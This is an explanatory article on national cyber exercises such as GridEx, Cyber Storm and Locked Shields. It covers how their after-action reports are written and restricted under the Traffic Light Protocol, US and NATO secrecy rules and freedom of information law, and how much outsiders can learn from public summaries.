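# Restricted after-action reports from national cyber exercises, and what outsiders can learn from them

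## What national cyber exercises are and how their findings are written up

A national cyber exercise is a rehearsal, usually a few days long, in which companies and government bodies practise their response to a large attack on the computer systems a country depends on. The organisers write a scenario and feed the players scripted events, called *injects*, to react to, such as a message that a control system has failed. Afterwards the organisers write an *after-action report*, which records what happened, what went wrong and what should change. Participants and some officials read it in full. Everybody else gets a *public summary*, the version the organiser has cleared for release, though the organiser may call that an after-action report too. How much outsiders can learn depends on what the summary leaves out of the full report and on what neither document includes.

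GridEx is the North American electricity industry's exercise. The Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center (E-ISAC), which circulates threat warnings among power companies, runs it every two years. E-ISAC is part of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability rules for the grid. According to NERC's *GridEx VII* page, the seventh edition, in November 2023, had more than 15,000 participants from about 250 organisations, including gas and telecommunications companies and the US and Canadian governments. Two years later, more than 370 organisations took part, according to the American Public Power Association (2025). Most of the activity is *distributed play*, in which each organisation runs its own version of the scenario at its own site. An invitation-only *executive tabletop* follows, where senior industry and government leaders talk through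 decisions in a shared scenario. NERC's budget, which comes from charges on the electricity industry and ultimately from its customers, covers the organising. Each utility presumably pays for its own staff's time.

Congress requires the Cyber Storm exercise, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sponsors it, so the federal budget pays for organising it. It has run since 2006, nominally every two years. The ninth edition, in April 2024, had over 2,200 participants, according to CISA's *Cyber Storm IX* page, and CISA planned a tenth for autumn 2026. Federal agencies, states, foreign governments and private companies take part. In a fact sheet, CISA invites lawyers, press officers and executives as well as technical staff. Participants stay at their usual workplaces, while planners run the exercise from a control cell in the Washington area.

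Locked Shields is an annual contest in which national and multinational *blue teams* defend computer networks against a *red team* of attackers. It is organised by the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) in Tallinn, which NATO accredits and member countries fund. CCDCOE's *World's largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn* (2026) dates the series from 2010. Ottis (2024), who has worked on the organising side throughout, traces it to a 2008 Estonian-Swedish exercise in *Learning from Cybersecurity Exercises*. The 2026 edition drew more than 4,000 people from 41 nations, according to SecurityWeek's *Locked Shields 2026* (2026). The Spanish Defence Staff (2026) described a blue team with members from the joint cyber command, the three armed forces, two police forces, private companies and public bodies.

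### Three kinds of exercise, three kinds of evidence

Planners in the United States classify exercises using terms from the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020), a doctrine that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) maintains for anyone who runs exercises. Its main division is between discussion-based exercises, where people talk, and operations-based exercises, where they act. The terms are also used outside the United States, and Ottis uses them to classify Locked Shields.

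In a tabletop exercise, such as the GridEx executive tabletop, a facilitator leads the players through a scenario and they say what they would do. An evaluator can learn from their answers who believes they have the authority to order a blackout, or that two agencies each assumed the other would decide. For questions of law and policy, this may be the best evidence available short of a real crisis. But the players don't carry out their decisions or test their equipment, so a chief executive's statement that the backup radios would be working within the hour is only an opinion.

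Players in a functional exercise do their jobs. The QIO Program (2024), a US programme for improving health care, puts the difference from a tabletop as "do vs. discuss". Cyber Storm is roughly of this kind: players receive injects at their own desks and respond under their organisation's own procedures, while the real networks carry on untouched. GridEx distributed play is similar, though NERC lets each organisation adapt the scenario, so the mix of doing and talking probably varies from site to site. Evaluators can now record when a warning went out and whether it reached the right person. They can't find out whether the attack would have got in, or whether the damaged servers would have come back, because the scenario's writers settled both in advance. (The announcement of the tenth edition, in HSToday's *CISA's Cyber Storm X Marks Two Decades of National Cybersecurity Preparedness Exercises*,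 has the term "full-scale", which in HSEEP means the most complex type of all. As a source of evidence about machines, Cyber Storm doesn't earn it.)

A live attack-and-defence exercise adds real intrusions on a cyber range, a closed network of mostly virtual machines that stands in for a country's systems. According to Ottis, Locked Shields in 2024 involved about 8,000 attacks on about 5,000 virtual and physical devices. Software checks whether each service is still up, the red team scores what it has stolen or defaced, and staff mark the written reports and the answers to legal problems. Some of this evidence doesn't depend on anyone's candour. All teams also start from identical conditions, so they can reasonably be compared, unlike two utilities in GridEx. But the exercise is artificial. Blue teams aren't allowed to disconnect their systems, the red team follows a fixed campaign plan,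 and no team is defending its own network. A poor score is evidence about a team's skill on the range, but only weak evidence about the power company in its home country.

### From objectives to an improvement plan

HSEEP is also the standard American model for writing up an exercise. The January 2020 edition, which replaced one from 2013, appears to be still current. FEMA reviews the doctrine every six years or as needed, and in June 2026 it invited comments on the programme's paperwork in a Federal Register notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). Organisers adapt the model. Cyber Storm's planners follow it closely enough to hold the same planning meetings under the same names, but for GridEx and Locked Shields the steps below are only a guide to what probably happens.

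Long before the exercise begins, senior leaders set priorities, the planning team turns them into objectives, and evaluators prepare a guide to what they should watch for under each objective. Suppose one objective is to notify the government within an hour of an attack. During the exercise, an evaluator at a utility sees the shift supervisor dial the number on the emergency card and get a dead line. The supervisor finds the right number after forty minutes, and the evaluator writes down the times.

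As soon as play ends, the players hold a *hotwash*, a short discussion to collect first observations. According to the QIO Program, the name comes from the US Army, where some soldiers doused their weapons in very hot water after firing to remove grit. FEMA's *Hot Wash*, a course page, recommends an experienced facilitator who can keep the discussion brief and constructive. For operations-based exercises, it also recommends a separate session for each functional area. The supervisor or the evaluator might mention the dead number during the hotwash.

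Players receive the participant survey at the same meeting. NASEMSO's *Participant Feedback Form*, a version of the standard form, starts with fields for the player's name, title and agency, followed by space for recommendations and corrective actions. The organisers summarise the answers in the after-action report, so even a frank answer is combined with everyone else's.

The evaluators then draft the report. They merge their notes, reconstruct the order of events, look for patterns across sites and try to trace each failure to its root cause. The dead number might matter less than the fact that nobody has been responsible for the emergency card since a reorganisation. The draft sets out strengths and areas for improvement against each objective.

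Participants review the draft at an after-action meeting. In its guidance, NCTCOG, a council of local governments in north Texas, asks them to agree on the strengths and weaknesses and to revise the proposed corrective actions. Executives from the 2023 GridEx tabletop did something similar when they met again in late March and agreed on E-ISAC's recommendations, Daily Energy Insider reported in *GridEx VII's security exercise shows need for industry and government to talk*.

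The final report follows some time later. NERC released its public report on GridEx VIII on 2 March 2026, a little over three months after play, as the American Public Power Association noted. The report comes with an *improvement plan*, a list of corrective actions, each with an owner and a date. An entry might be "Utility's emergency manager to verify all contact numbers by 1 June". An agenda from the Hawaii Office of Homeland Security, *After-Action Meeting (AAM) Agenda* (2024), places the plan in the report's appendices and ends with distribution "to all relevant agencies", with no mention of the public.

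The sponsor largely decides who else may read the report. FEMA's template, *After-Action Report/Improvement Plan* (2020), has a blank at the top for a "protective marking, as appropriate", which the sponsoring organisation fills in under whatever secrecy rules and sharing labels apply. AFDO's *After Action Report/Improvement Plan* (2025), a variant for food regulators, limits distribution to people with a need to know.

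### Four points at which information drops out

If a public summary doesn't mention dead telephone numbers, readers can't conclude that the numbers worked. The finding may have been lost at any of four points, which differ in whether a record survives and who holds it.

The failure may never have been *observed*. Perhaps the evaluator was in another room, or the guide had no line for it because notification wasn't among the objectives. Failures are easier to miss when the players are elsewhere. CISA's *Prepared Together* recounts that about a hundred planners gathered at the agency's headquarters for the ninth Cyber Storm to run an exercise for over 2,200 players in other places. That is one planner for about every twenty-two players, and the planners also had to manage the injects. An event that nobody noted can't be recovered later, however open the organizers are. In a live exercise, the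 range's software logs an outage whether or not anyone is looking, but it doesn't record a supervisor's confusion.

A utility's own staff may also notice a problem and not tell the organisers, so it is *not reported by the participant*. Exercises run at the players' own sites are prone to this because the central organisers depend on what each site chooses to pass on. A supervisor who has written his name and employer at the top of a feedback form may prefer not to add that his emergency card was years out of date. CISA tries to reduce this reluctance by offering players a "no-fault learning environment", but how well that works is hard to measure because the organisers can't count problems that nobody reports to them. Any record of the problem would be held by the utility, and if the utility is a private company, a freedom of information request (a legal demand for records held by a government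 body) won't ordinarily cover the company's own files.

A finding can also reach the draft and be *removed in review*. This is often right, since the evaluator may have misread the clock or missed that the supervisor had already sent the warning by email, and the people who were in the room are best placed to correct such mistakes. But a meeting that works by consensus gives every participant some power over the wording. "The supervisor could not reach the government for forty minutes" can become "participants identified opportunities to strengthen contact procedures", which is still true but nearly useless to anyone who wasn't there. CISA lists a voice in interpreting the findings among the reasons to join Cyber Storm. From the published report alone, readers can't tell whether a finding was removed because it was wrong or because it was embarrassing. The original wording survives in the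 evaluators' notes and earlier drafts, if the organiser keeps them. AFDO's template marks every version except the last as "Draft", so somebody with access to the drafts and the final version could compare them.

The last of the four losses is the finding that appears in the final report but is *withheld from release*. An identifiable body holds the complete record, so this is the only one of the four that a decision to publish would reverse. A finding can be withheld entirely or released only in vague terms. The Spanish Defence Staff, for example, announced that its blue team had finished Locked Shields 2026 with a score in the "mid-range" but did not give the exact score. Withholding can also affect some parts of a document more than others. CISA's *Cyber Storm IX After Action Report* (2024), which is labelled for unrestricted sharing, has two appendices, a participant list and a summary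 of the exercise's design. It does not append an improvement plan with the owners and dates that would let an outsider check whether anyone fixed the problems.

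## The rules that decide who may read a report

CISA's public report on the ninth Cyber Storm is labelled TLP:CLEAR, which means anyone may share it. TLP stands for Traffic Light Protocol, a set of colour labels that the source of a document uses to tell recipients how far they may share it. The labels are common on exercise reports but have no legal force. Several other restrictions are legally binding, and an outsider who wants a withheld finding needs to know which one applies and which organisation has the document.

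### The Traffic Light Protocol

FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, is an international association of people who deal with computer attacks. A special interest group of its members governs the protocol. The group drafted a common set of definitions at a conference in Seoul in 2016 and began revising them in 2020, and FIRST released version 2.0 in August 2022. It has four colours, one of which has a stricter variant:

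- TLP:RED is for the individual recipients only. Somebody who hears RED information in a meeting can't repeat it to a colleague who wasn't there.
- TLP:AMBER+STRICT lets recipients share the information inside their own organisation, with people who need to know it.
- TLP:AMBER lets them share it with their organisation's clients as well, again where there is a need to know.
- TLP:GREEN allows sharing throughout a community, but not on a public website. If the source hasn't named the community, recipients should assume it means people who work in cyber security.
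- TLP:CLEAR sets no limit apart from copyright.

The choice between AMBER and AMBER+STRICT matters most when the recipient has many clients. A security company that monitors the networks of two hundred utilities could tell all of them about an AMBER finding that affects them. Under AMBER+STRICT, it would have to keep the finding among its own staff. A GREEN report on a large exercise could reach thousands of readers within the rules.

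The source chooses the label. Under the first version of the standard, FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, the source must also make sure recipients understand the rules, and recipients need the source's explicit permission to share more widely. A journalist who hears of a GREEN report can therefore ask the organiser to relabel it, but the organiser can refuse without giving a reason, there is no appeal, and labels don't expire.

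People mostly obey the labels because a source whose label has been ignored once will stop sharing information. An information-sharing group can also write the protocol into its membership agreement, in which case a leak may be a breach of contract. The protocol still isn't law, and the standard includes a disclaimer that the labels aren't meant to affect freedom of information laws. An agency that holds a RED document therefore can't refuse a freedom of information request merely because the document is RED.

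Version 1.0 used the name WHITE for the unrestricted label, now called CLEAR. Older public exercise reports therefore have WHITE on their covers where newer ones have CLEAR, but what readers may do with them is the same. The label also appears on everyday notices. WaterISAC, which circulates warnings among water utilities, put "(TLP:CLEAR)" at the head of its *CISA Announces New ANCHOR-CI System for Public-Private Infrastructure Security Collaboration* (2026).

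### American restrictions with legal force

In the United States, four kinds of legal protection could apply to an exercise finding. They differ in who can invoke them and how an outsider can challenge them.

| Protection | Who applies it | What it covers | How long it lasts | How to challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Officials with authority delegated from the president | Information under government control whose release could be expected to damage national security | Usually up to 10 or 25 years, with exceptions for longer | Anyone can request a declassification review and appeal to an interagency panel |
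| Controlled unclassified information (CUI) | Federal agencies, under rules from the National Archives | Unclassified information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or allows agencies to protect | Until the agency lifts the control | Authorised holders can dispute the marking; outsiders can make a freedom of information request |
| Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information (CEII) | The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and the Department of Energy | Sensitive details of energy infrastructure, such as engineering designs and vulnerabilities | Up to five years, renewable | Appeal to the agency, then to a federal court |
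| Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII) | CISA, when a company asks for it | Non-public security information that an infrastructure owner volunteers to the government | No fixed end | No special procedure; a requester can sue and argue that the information never qualified |

*Classification* restricts information to people with a security clearance and a need to know. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, sets three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, according to how much damage a release could do. Information about weaknesses in infrastructure can qualify if it bears on national security and the government owns, produces or controls it. A utility's note that its own telephones failed doesn't become secret just because it is alarming, but it might if an official combined it with intelligence that a foreign military had broken into the telephone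 company. The order forbids officials to classify information to hide inefficiency or avoid embarrassment, but outsiders who can't read a document will struggle to show that this has happened.

*CUI* is much broader. Agencies used to have their own labels for sensitive documents that weren't secret, and "For Official Use Only" was probably the most familiar. Obama ordered a single system in 2010, but the old label is still on many documents. CUI rules govern how officials and contractors store a document and whom they may send it to. Under the programme's regulations, an agency that wants to refuse a freedom of information request has to look at the document's content and find an exemption, whatever the marking.

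*CEII* matters most for GridEx because it concerns the power grid. Congress strengthened the protection in 2015 by amending the Federal Power Act, so that neither federal nor state disclosure laws can force the release of designated information about critical electric infrastructure. A circuit diagram for a named control room would almost certainly qualify, but a statement that backup communications failed somewhere in North America would probably be too general. Unusually, FERC also lets researchers with a good reason apply for access if they sign a non-disclosure agreement. That may be enough for a researcher who wants to understand a problem, but it doesn't allow them to publish what they learn.

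Under a 2002 law, an infrastructure owner can send security information to CISA with a statement asking for it to be protected as *Protected Critical Infrastructure Information* (PCII). If CISA's staff confirm that it qualifies, the information is exempt from federal, state and local disclosure laws, and a federal employee who knowingly leaks it can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year. A company that a finding would embarrass can therefore request the strongest protection available for unclassified information. However, the law protects only the submission, and doesn't stop an agency from using or releasing the same fact if the agency learned it independently.

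### Freedom of information requests

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone ask a US federal agency for its records. The agency has twenty working days to respond, although complicated requests often take months or years. It can withhold only what falls under one of nine exemptions, and it has to release whatever it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. For an exercise report, an agency would most likely turn to one of these:

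- Exemption 1 covers classified information.
- Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects, which brings in CEII and PCII.
- Exemption 4 covers confidential business information. The Supreme Court made it easier to use in 2019, when it ruled in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* that the government needn't show that release would cause substantial competitive harm.
- Exemption 5 covers an agency's internal deliberations, including many drafts.
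- Exemption 6 covers personal details, such as the name of the supervisor who rang the wrong number.
- Exemption 7 covers some law-enforcement records, including those whose release could endanger somebody's life.

Agencies once read Exemption 2, which concerns internal personnel rules, as covering almost anything that might help someone get around security. The Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), a case about maps of explosives stores. Agencies now need a more specific basis for withholding a document than a general worry that it would help attackers. This makes a CEII designation or a PCII submission more useful to anyone who wants an exercise finding kept private.

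When participants remove findings in review, the agency can often use Exemption 5 to withhold the evaluators' drafts as part of its deliberations. That protection ends when the record is 25 years old. Most other exemptions have no fixed time limit and last as long as the reason for them.

A requester who is refused can appeal within the agency and then sue. The judge considers the question afresh and can read the disputed pages in private, and the agency must justify each deletion. This gives a patient requester with a lawyer a real check on the agency's decision. Requests can also succeed without a lawsuit, and files from the first Cyber Storm exercise were released in 2008 after a request.

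### Records that a private organisation holds

The Act helps only if an agency has the document. It applies to federal agencies and to corporations that the government owns or controls. NERC, which runs GridEx through E-ISAC, is a private non-profit corporation. FERC certified it to write and enforce reliability standards and supervises that work, but this doesn't make NERC an agency. On an ordinary reading of the Act, NERC can decline a request for its unpublished GridEx reports.

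In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), a group of doctors wanted the raw data from a diabetes study that the government had paid for. The government had a right to obtain the data from the private researchers but had never done so, and the Supreme Court held that the data weren't agency records. By the same reasoning, a GridEx report isn't an agency record just because FERC *could* demand it. In *Department of Justice v. Tax Analysts* (1989), the Court held that a document is an agency record only if the agency created or obtained it and controls it when the request arrives.

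How officials receive a report can determine whether the public has any right to request it. If a NERC employee emails the report to a FERC official, who files it and uses it at work, FERC has a record and needs an exemption to withhold it. If the official reads the report on a screen in NERC's office and leaves without a copy, the public can probably request only the official's own notes. An organiser that wants to brief the government without creating public records therefore has a reason to show the report on a screen instead of sending it.

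Utilities themselves vary. Cities own many of the American ones, and state public-records laws generally reach those, unlike investor-owned companies. The federal government owns some power producers outright, including the Tennessee Valley Authority, which has to answer federal requests. Two neighbouring control rooms could have the same failure in the same exercise, and a local reporter might have a right to ask for the paperwork from only one of them. (The reporter might still not get it, since many states exempt security information.)

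### NATO's markings

NATO has four levels of classified information: COSMIC TOP SECRET, NATO SECRET, NATO CONFIDENTIAL and NATO RESTRICTED. Below them is NATO UNCLASSIFIED. Under NATO's 2002 policy on non-classified information, documents with this marking are for official use, and only people and organisations that need them for NATO's purposes should have access. Releasing one to the public takes a separate decision, though many readers would assume from the name that anybody can have it. In American terms, the marking is closer to CUI than to TLP:CLEAR.

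The originator of a NATO document chooses its marking, and other holders need the originator's consent to release it more widely. No freedom of information law applies to NATO itself, and its archive generally considers documents for disclosure only after about thirty years. Citizens of a member country can ask their own government for its copy, but governments commonly refuse when release would harm relations with an ally or an international body.

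It is less certain how far these rules apply to Locked Shields, because its organiser, CCDCOE, is outside NATO's command structure and the blue teams belong to national governments. A feedback report to a Spanish team might carry a NATO marking, a Spanish one or a TLP label.

### Two American arrangements in late 2026

Companies also decide how much to tell the government. Two legal arrangements meant to encourage them to share information have been unstable since 2025.

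The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (often called "CISA 2015", though it is separate from the agency CISA) protects companies that share certain information about cyber threats with the government or one another. When the act lapses, companies lose protections against lawsuits, freedom of information requests, antitrust claims and regulators' use of what they have shared (Mondaq, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses*). It lapsed on 30 September 2025, and Congress renewed it on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026*, 2026). After another gap of several days, a funding bill enacted on 3 February renewed it until the end of September (Inside Privacy, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*). A further stopgap passed by the House extended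 it through 11 December (MeriTalk, *House Passes Stopgap Funding Bill With Key Tech Program Extensions*).

Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reported in October that a long renewal had support from industry and both parties, but that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, wouldn't agree to one without a provision on free speech. The House put an extension to 2035 into its annual defence bill, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. By December, some senior lawmakers feared that the defence bill would fail for the first time in decades, according to Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline* reported early that month that Congress hadn't agreed on another stopgap. The Act was still in force in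 early December 2026 but had only days left to run.

This probably matters less for exercise reports than lobbyists suggest. The Act covers "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures", such as the internet address an attack came from, a flaw in a piece of software or a way of blocking an intrusion. Exercise attacks are fictional, and the findings are mostly about people and procedures. The Act might cover a real software flaw found during an exercise, but not an out-of-date telephone number. The effect is more likely to be indirect, because a company's lawyers, unsure what the law will be next month, may advise it to tell the government less about everything.

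The other arrangement covers meetings of groups that advise the government. The Federal Advisory Committee Act normally requires these groups to announce their meetings, admit the public unless there is a specific ground for closing a meeting, and make their papers available. The President's National Infrastructure Advisory Council follows these rules, so when it planned to close part of a meeting, CISA had to announce the closure in its *Notice of President's National Infrastructure Advisory Council Meeting* (2024).

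From 2006, the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) let companies and officials talk without those requirements. To explain why, the Department of Homeland Security's founding notice (2006) quoted advisers who warned that public disclosure would show enemies how to attack infrastructure most effectively. The department abolished CIPAC in March 2025. According to FDD's *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026), some industries then pulled back; the oil and gas sector, for example, stopped giving the government the findings of its cyber working group. This is fairly good evidence that companies withhold findings when they lose legal protection, although it comes from one sector's working group and did not involve an exercise.

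On 1 July 2026, the department announced CIPAC's replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience–Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). It is exempt from the Advisory Committee Act, and HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI* describes CIPAC as operating outside the same Act. CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity* therefore seems to be mistaken in presenting the exemption as a key difference between the two. The clearer change is that CISA's director now has the final say over membership, whereas industries used to choose their own representatives.

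HSToday also noted that the founding notice lacks many of the details in CIPAC's charter, including those on membership lists, meetings and record-keeping. HSToday expects later bylaws to include them. Until they do, outsiders can't know what records the councils will keep. ANCHOR-CI has an initial term of two years, according to *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026). *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (Geller, 2026) reported in September that the agency was still setting up the structure.

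The public has no right to attend or to receive advance notice when one of these councils discusses an exercise. But the councils' exemption from the Advisory Committee Act doesn't extend to the Freedom of Information Act. Minutes in CISA's files are still agency records, and CISA would need a legal ground to withhold them.

### What each reader would receive

Suppose that during GridEx distributed play, a control room can't reach its backup site for six hours. The utility had bought two separate links for exactly this situation, but both turn out to run through the same telephone exchange, where a real fault occurs on the day. (The finding is invented, and so is all the wording below.)

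The utility is an investor-owned company, and its full account stays inside the company under AMBER+STRICT. It sends E-ISAC a shorter account marked AMBER. With the utility's permission, E-ISAC removes the name and circulates the lesson to other power companies as GREEN. A manager also emails the full account to an official at FERC, which takes some courage because FERC oversees the rules on backup control centres. The official files it, and FERC designates the sensitive parts as CEII.

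| Reader | What governs access | What they receive |
|---|---|---|
| The utility's engineers | TLP:AMBER+STRICT | Everything, including staff names, times and circuit diagrams |
| E-ISAC's analysts | TLP:AMBER | The utility's name, the six hours and the cause, without the diagrams |
| Other power companies | TLP:GREEN | "One participant lost contact with its backup site for six hours because both links used the same telephone exchange." |
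| The FERC official | CEII | The full account |
| A researcher whom FERC approves | CEII and a non-disclosure agreement | Some or all of the technical account, with no right to publish it |
| A freedom of information requester | Exemptions 3 and 6 | A copy with the names, location and technical details blacked out |
| Everyone else | TLP:CLEAR | "Organisations should test communications with their backup sites." |

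The public sentence is accurate and sensible advice, but it omits that a failure occurred, how long it lasted and that paying for two links had added no safety. The GREEN version includes all three facts without identifying the utility. An attacker could perhaps learn from it to look for shared telephone exchanges, but that is already well known among people who plan such attacks.

If the manager had never sent the email, the FERC official, the researcher and the requester would all have received nothing. If the manager had sent the account to CISA and asked for PCII protection, the requester would probably have received less than under CEII, and would have had no five-year date after which to try again. A classified version would exist only if someone in government had added secret intelligence, perhaps about a foreign group's interest in that telephone exchange. The engineers who had to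 reroute the links might then not have been allowed to read all of it.

The outcome would also change if the same control room had been taking part in Cyber Storm. CISA runs that exercise, so a note its staff made about the six hours would immediately be an agency record. CISA might well withhold most of it as confidential business information, but a requester could demand it, appeal and take the agency to court. If only the utility's own observer had written down the failure, and had kept the note, CISA would have no record to request.

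## GridEx: what the public report contains and where its numbers come from

Because NERC is a private corporation, outsiders mostly depend on what it chooses to publish about GridEx. NERC released its report on GridEx VII in April 2024, about five months after the exercise. That month Jesse Sythe, who manages the GridEx programme, presented the findings to Texas RE, the organisation that monitors compliance with NERC's standards in most of Texas. His slides, which have the same title as the report, *GridEx VII Lessons Learned Report* (Sythe, 2024), describe distributed play as a "real-time, decentralized, operational exercise" in which a hostile state attacks the grid both physically and through its computers.

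Many of the gaps in the report exist because the exercise was decentralized. E-ISAC's staff wrote the scenario but weren't in the control rooms where people played it.

### A survey instead of observers

E-ISAC relied on a survey of the 252 participating organisations to find out what had happened. Just under a third of them (82) completed it.

Doing this any other way would have been hard. Even two observers per organisation would have meant finding more than 500 people who understood grid operations and could spare two days. Companies might also have refused to let them in, because NERC can fine utilities that break its reliability standards. NERC keeps E-ISAC separate from its enforcement staff so that companies will share information, but a utility's lawyers might still object to a visitor from NERC taking notes on operators' mistakes.

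A survey is a reasonable way to collect some kinds of information. A company's lead planner should know whether anybody called the state government, but is less likely to know that a shift supervisor misread an alarm for twenty minutes.

### How 70 answers became 15,000 players

The best-known number from GridEx VII, its more than 15,000 participants, is an estimate. Seventy organisations gave a usable answer when the survey asked how many people had played, and the organisers multiplied the average per organisation by 252.

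A total of 15,000 implies an average of about 60 players per organisation, so the 70 organisations that answered reported roughly 4,200 players between them. The other 10,800 or so are an extrapolation to organisations that didn't answer. If those organisations had averaged 20 players each, the true total would have been about 7,800. A few large companies could also skew the estimate, since one utility reporting 1,000 players would have added 3,600 to the total.

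An estimate like this is fine if readers know it is one. But NERC's *GridEx VII Report Highlights Further Action to Enhance Grid Resilience*, the announcement that accompanied the report, stated simply that more than 15,000 participants "took part". Utility Dive then attributed the same figure to officials. Readers of only the announcement or the news would reasonably have assumed that NERC had a list of names.

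### Who spoke to whom

The survey's figures on coordination are more informative, because they concern something the exercise was meant to test. Of the organisations that answered, 51% had coordinated with their reliability coordinator, 44% with their state or provincial government and 7% with water utilities. If all 82 answered these questions, that comes to about 42, 36 and 6 organisations.

Only about half of the respondents coordinated with their reliability coordinator, which monitors the grid across a region and can order utilities to cut off customers to prevent a wider collapse. This seems worrying, because in a real attack on several utilities at once, the coordinator would probably be the first to see that their problems were connected. There may be innocent explanations, though. A small utility that only delivers power to homes might normally deal with a larger neighbour, which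 would speak to the coordinator on its behalf. In other places, the coordinator may not have taken part in the exercise.

The 7% figure for water is harder to explain. Water utilities need electricity for their pumps, and many power stations need water for cooling, so a long blackout would soon become a problem for both. Perhaps few planners included a water failure in their version of the scenario, in which case the figure reflects what the companies chose to practise rather than failed attempts to reach the water utilities. The percentage alone isn't enough to tell which happened, but it is still one of the more useful numbers in the report. NERC could ask the same question after every exercise and publish the trend.

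### Four recommendations from the executives

The evidence from the executive tabletop is different because the organisers could hear the discussion themselves. The tabletop produced four recommendations. According to Daily Energy Insider's summary, these covered keeping voice and data communications working, operating the grid during long disruptions to electricity markets, and coordination between industry and the federal governments in a major crisis.

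In much of North America, the grid operator runs auctions to decide which power stations will generate and what they will be paid. If an attack disabled the auction software for weeks, engineers could still tell power stations to run, but someone would have to decide which ones, at what price and under whose authority. Fuel suppliers would want to know who was going to pay them. A tabletop exercise is a good way to find such gaps because they mostly involve rules and money.

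The recommendations are less definite than the problems behind them. Some of the four begin with "evaluate" or "continue discussing", which an organisation can do by holding a meeting. In Daily Energy Insider's summary, the industry is "potentially deploying" options for communications, which doesn't commit it to deploying any. It would be much easier to check an instruction to install a satellite link between two named control rooms by a certain date.

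NERC has little power over many of the organisations that would have to act on the recommendations. It can't tell a telephone company to fit larger batteries or a government department to change its emergency procedures. It can propose a mandatory standard for utilities, but that usually takes years and, in the United States, needs FERC's approval. Executives from different companies and governments also had to agree on the wording, and "evaluate" is easier to agree on than "buy". These constraints may explain why the recommendations are vague, which makes them hard for outsiders to follow up.

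### What isn't in the report

The GridEx VII report doesn't give the times players took to notice the attack or restore power. Most of these times were probably never collected centrally, since E-ISAC had no observers on site. But E-ISAC takes part in GridEx in its own role, receiving warnings from the players, so it probably has messages showing when each company first raised the alarm. If so, it could publish the typical delay without identifying anybody.

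Each company's planner decides how much simulated damage the company suffers and how long repairs take. One planner might destroy two transformers and another ten, so national restoration figures would be less informative than they appear. A company could learn from comparing its restoration time with its own plan, but a ranking of companies would mostly reflect how hard their planners had made the exercise.

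The report also doesn't list failures by organisation or by type. E-ISAC presumably knows which 82 organisations completed the survey, so if their answers describe failures, it has withheld the names. It has good reason to, because few companies would answer the next survey if it published them. The survey collected nothing from the other 170 organisations. A count of failures by type would raise fewer objections. E-ISAC could report how many respondents lost contact with a backup site, for example, without identifying any of them, but only if the survey had asked.

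The companies' own after-action reports, which probably contain most of the detail, are also missing because they stayed inside the companies. Many of them likely exist because of a NERC standard, CIP-008, which requires utilities to test their plans for responding to cyber attacks on their more important control systems at least once every 15 months. A utility can use an exercise such as GridEx as the test. It then has 90 days to record what it learned, or that it learned nothing, and to update the plan.

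The auditors who check compliance with CIP-008 can ask to see this paperwork, so they might read a candid account of a failure that E-ISAC staff never hear about. NERC's rules treat what the auditors collect as confidential, so the public doesn't see it either. A utility that knows an auditor may read the document has a reason to write it carefully.

### Comparing the editions

NERC has published a report on each recent GridEx. The 15,000 stands out among the participation figures in these reports. The last column is simple division.

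| Edition | Distributed play | Organisations | Individual players | Players per organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GridEx IV | November 2017 | 450 | 6,500 | 14 |
| GridEx V | November 2019 | 526 | Over 7,000 | 13 |
| GridEx VI | November 2021 | 293 | About 3,000 | 10 |
| GridEx VII | November 2023 | 252 | Over 15,000 (estimated from 70 answers) | 60 |
| GridEx VIII | November 2025 | Over 370 | – | – |

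Between 2021 and 2023, the number of organisations fell by about a seventh while the number of players rose fivefold. The pandemic probably kept some people away in 2021, but it can't account for the whole difference, since the average number of players per organisation in 2023 was also more than four times that of 2019. Companies may have become much more enthusiastic and brought in whole departments, but it seems more likely that most of the increase comes from a change in how NERC arrived at the number. The player counts are therefore poor evidence that the industry is taking security more seriously.

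The number of participating organisations is a safer basis for comparison, and it gives a less flattering picture. The American Public Power Association correctly reported that participation in GridEx VIII rose by 48% from the previous edition, but the exercise was still smaller than in 2017 or 2019. This count is also imperfect, because an organisation that sends one person to watch might count the same as one that fills a control room for two days.

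The report on GridEx V also marked the exercise's objectives as "Achieved" or "Partially Achieved". These are grades for the exercise more than for the grid, because GridEx could have achieved objectives such as gathering lessons and involving senior leaders even if every utility had failed to restore power. The organisers were also grading their own work. Even so, "Partially Achieved" is a public admission that something fell short, and outsiders can ask about it two years later. A list of recommendations is harder to follow up in this way because it doesn't show how far the exercise fell short of what its planners wanted.

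### GridEx VIII

According to the American Public Power Association, the March 2026 report on GridEx VIII summarises the observations and recommendations from both parts of the exercise. It also covers the scenario, the participation figures and improvements planned for GridEx IX in 2027. RTO Insider's *GridEx VIII Highlighted Areas for Improvement* (2026) describes a scenario that included a sporting event, drones and military threats. Participants again helped write the lessons.

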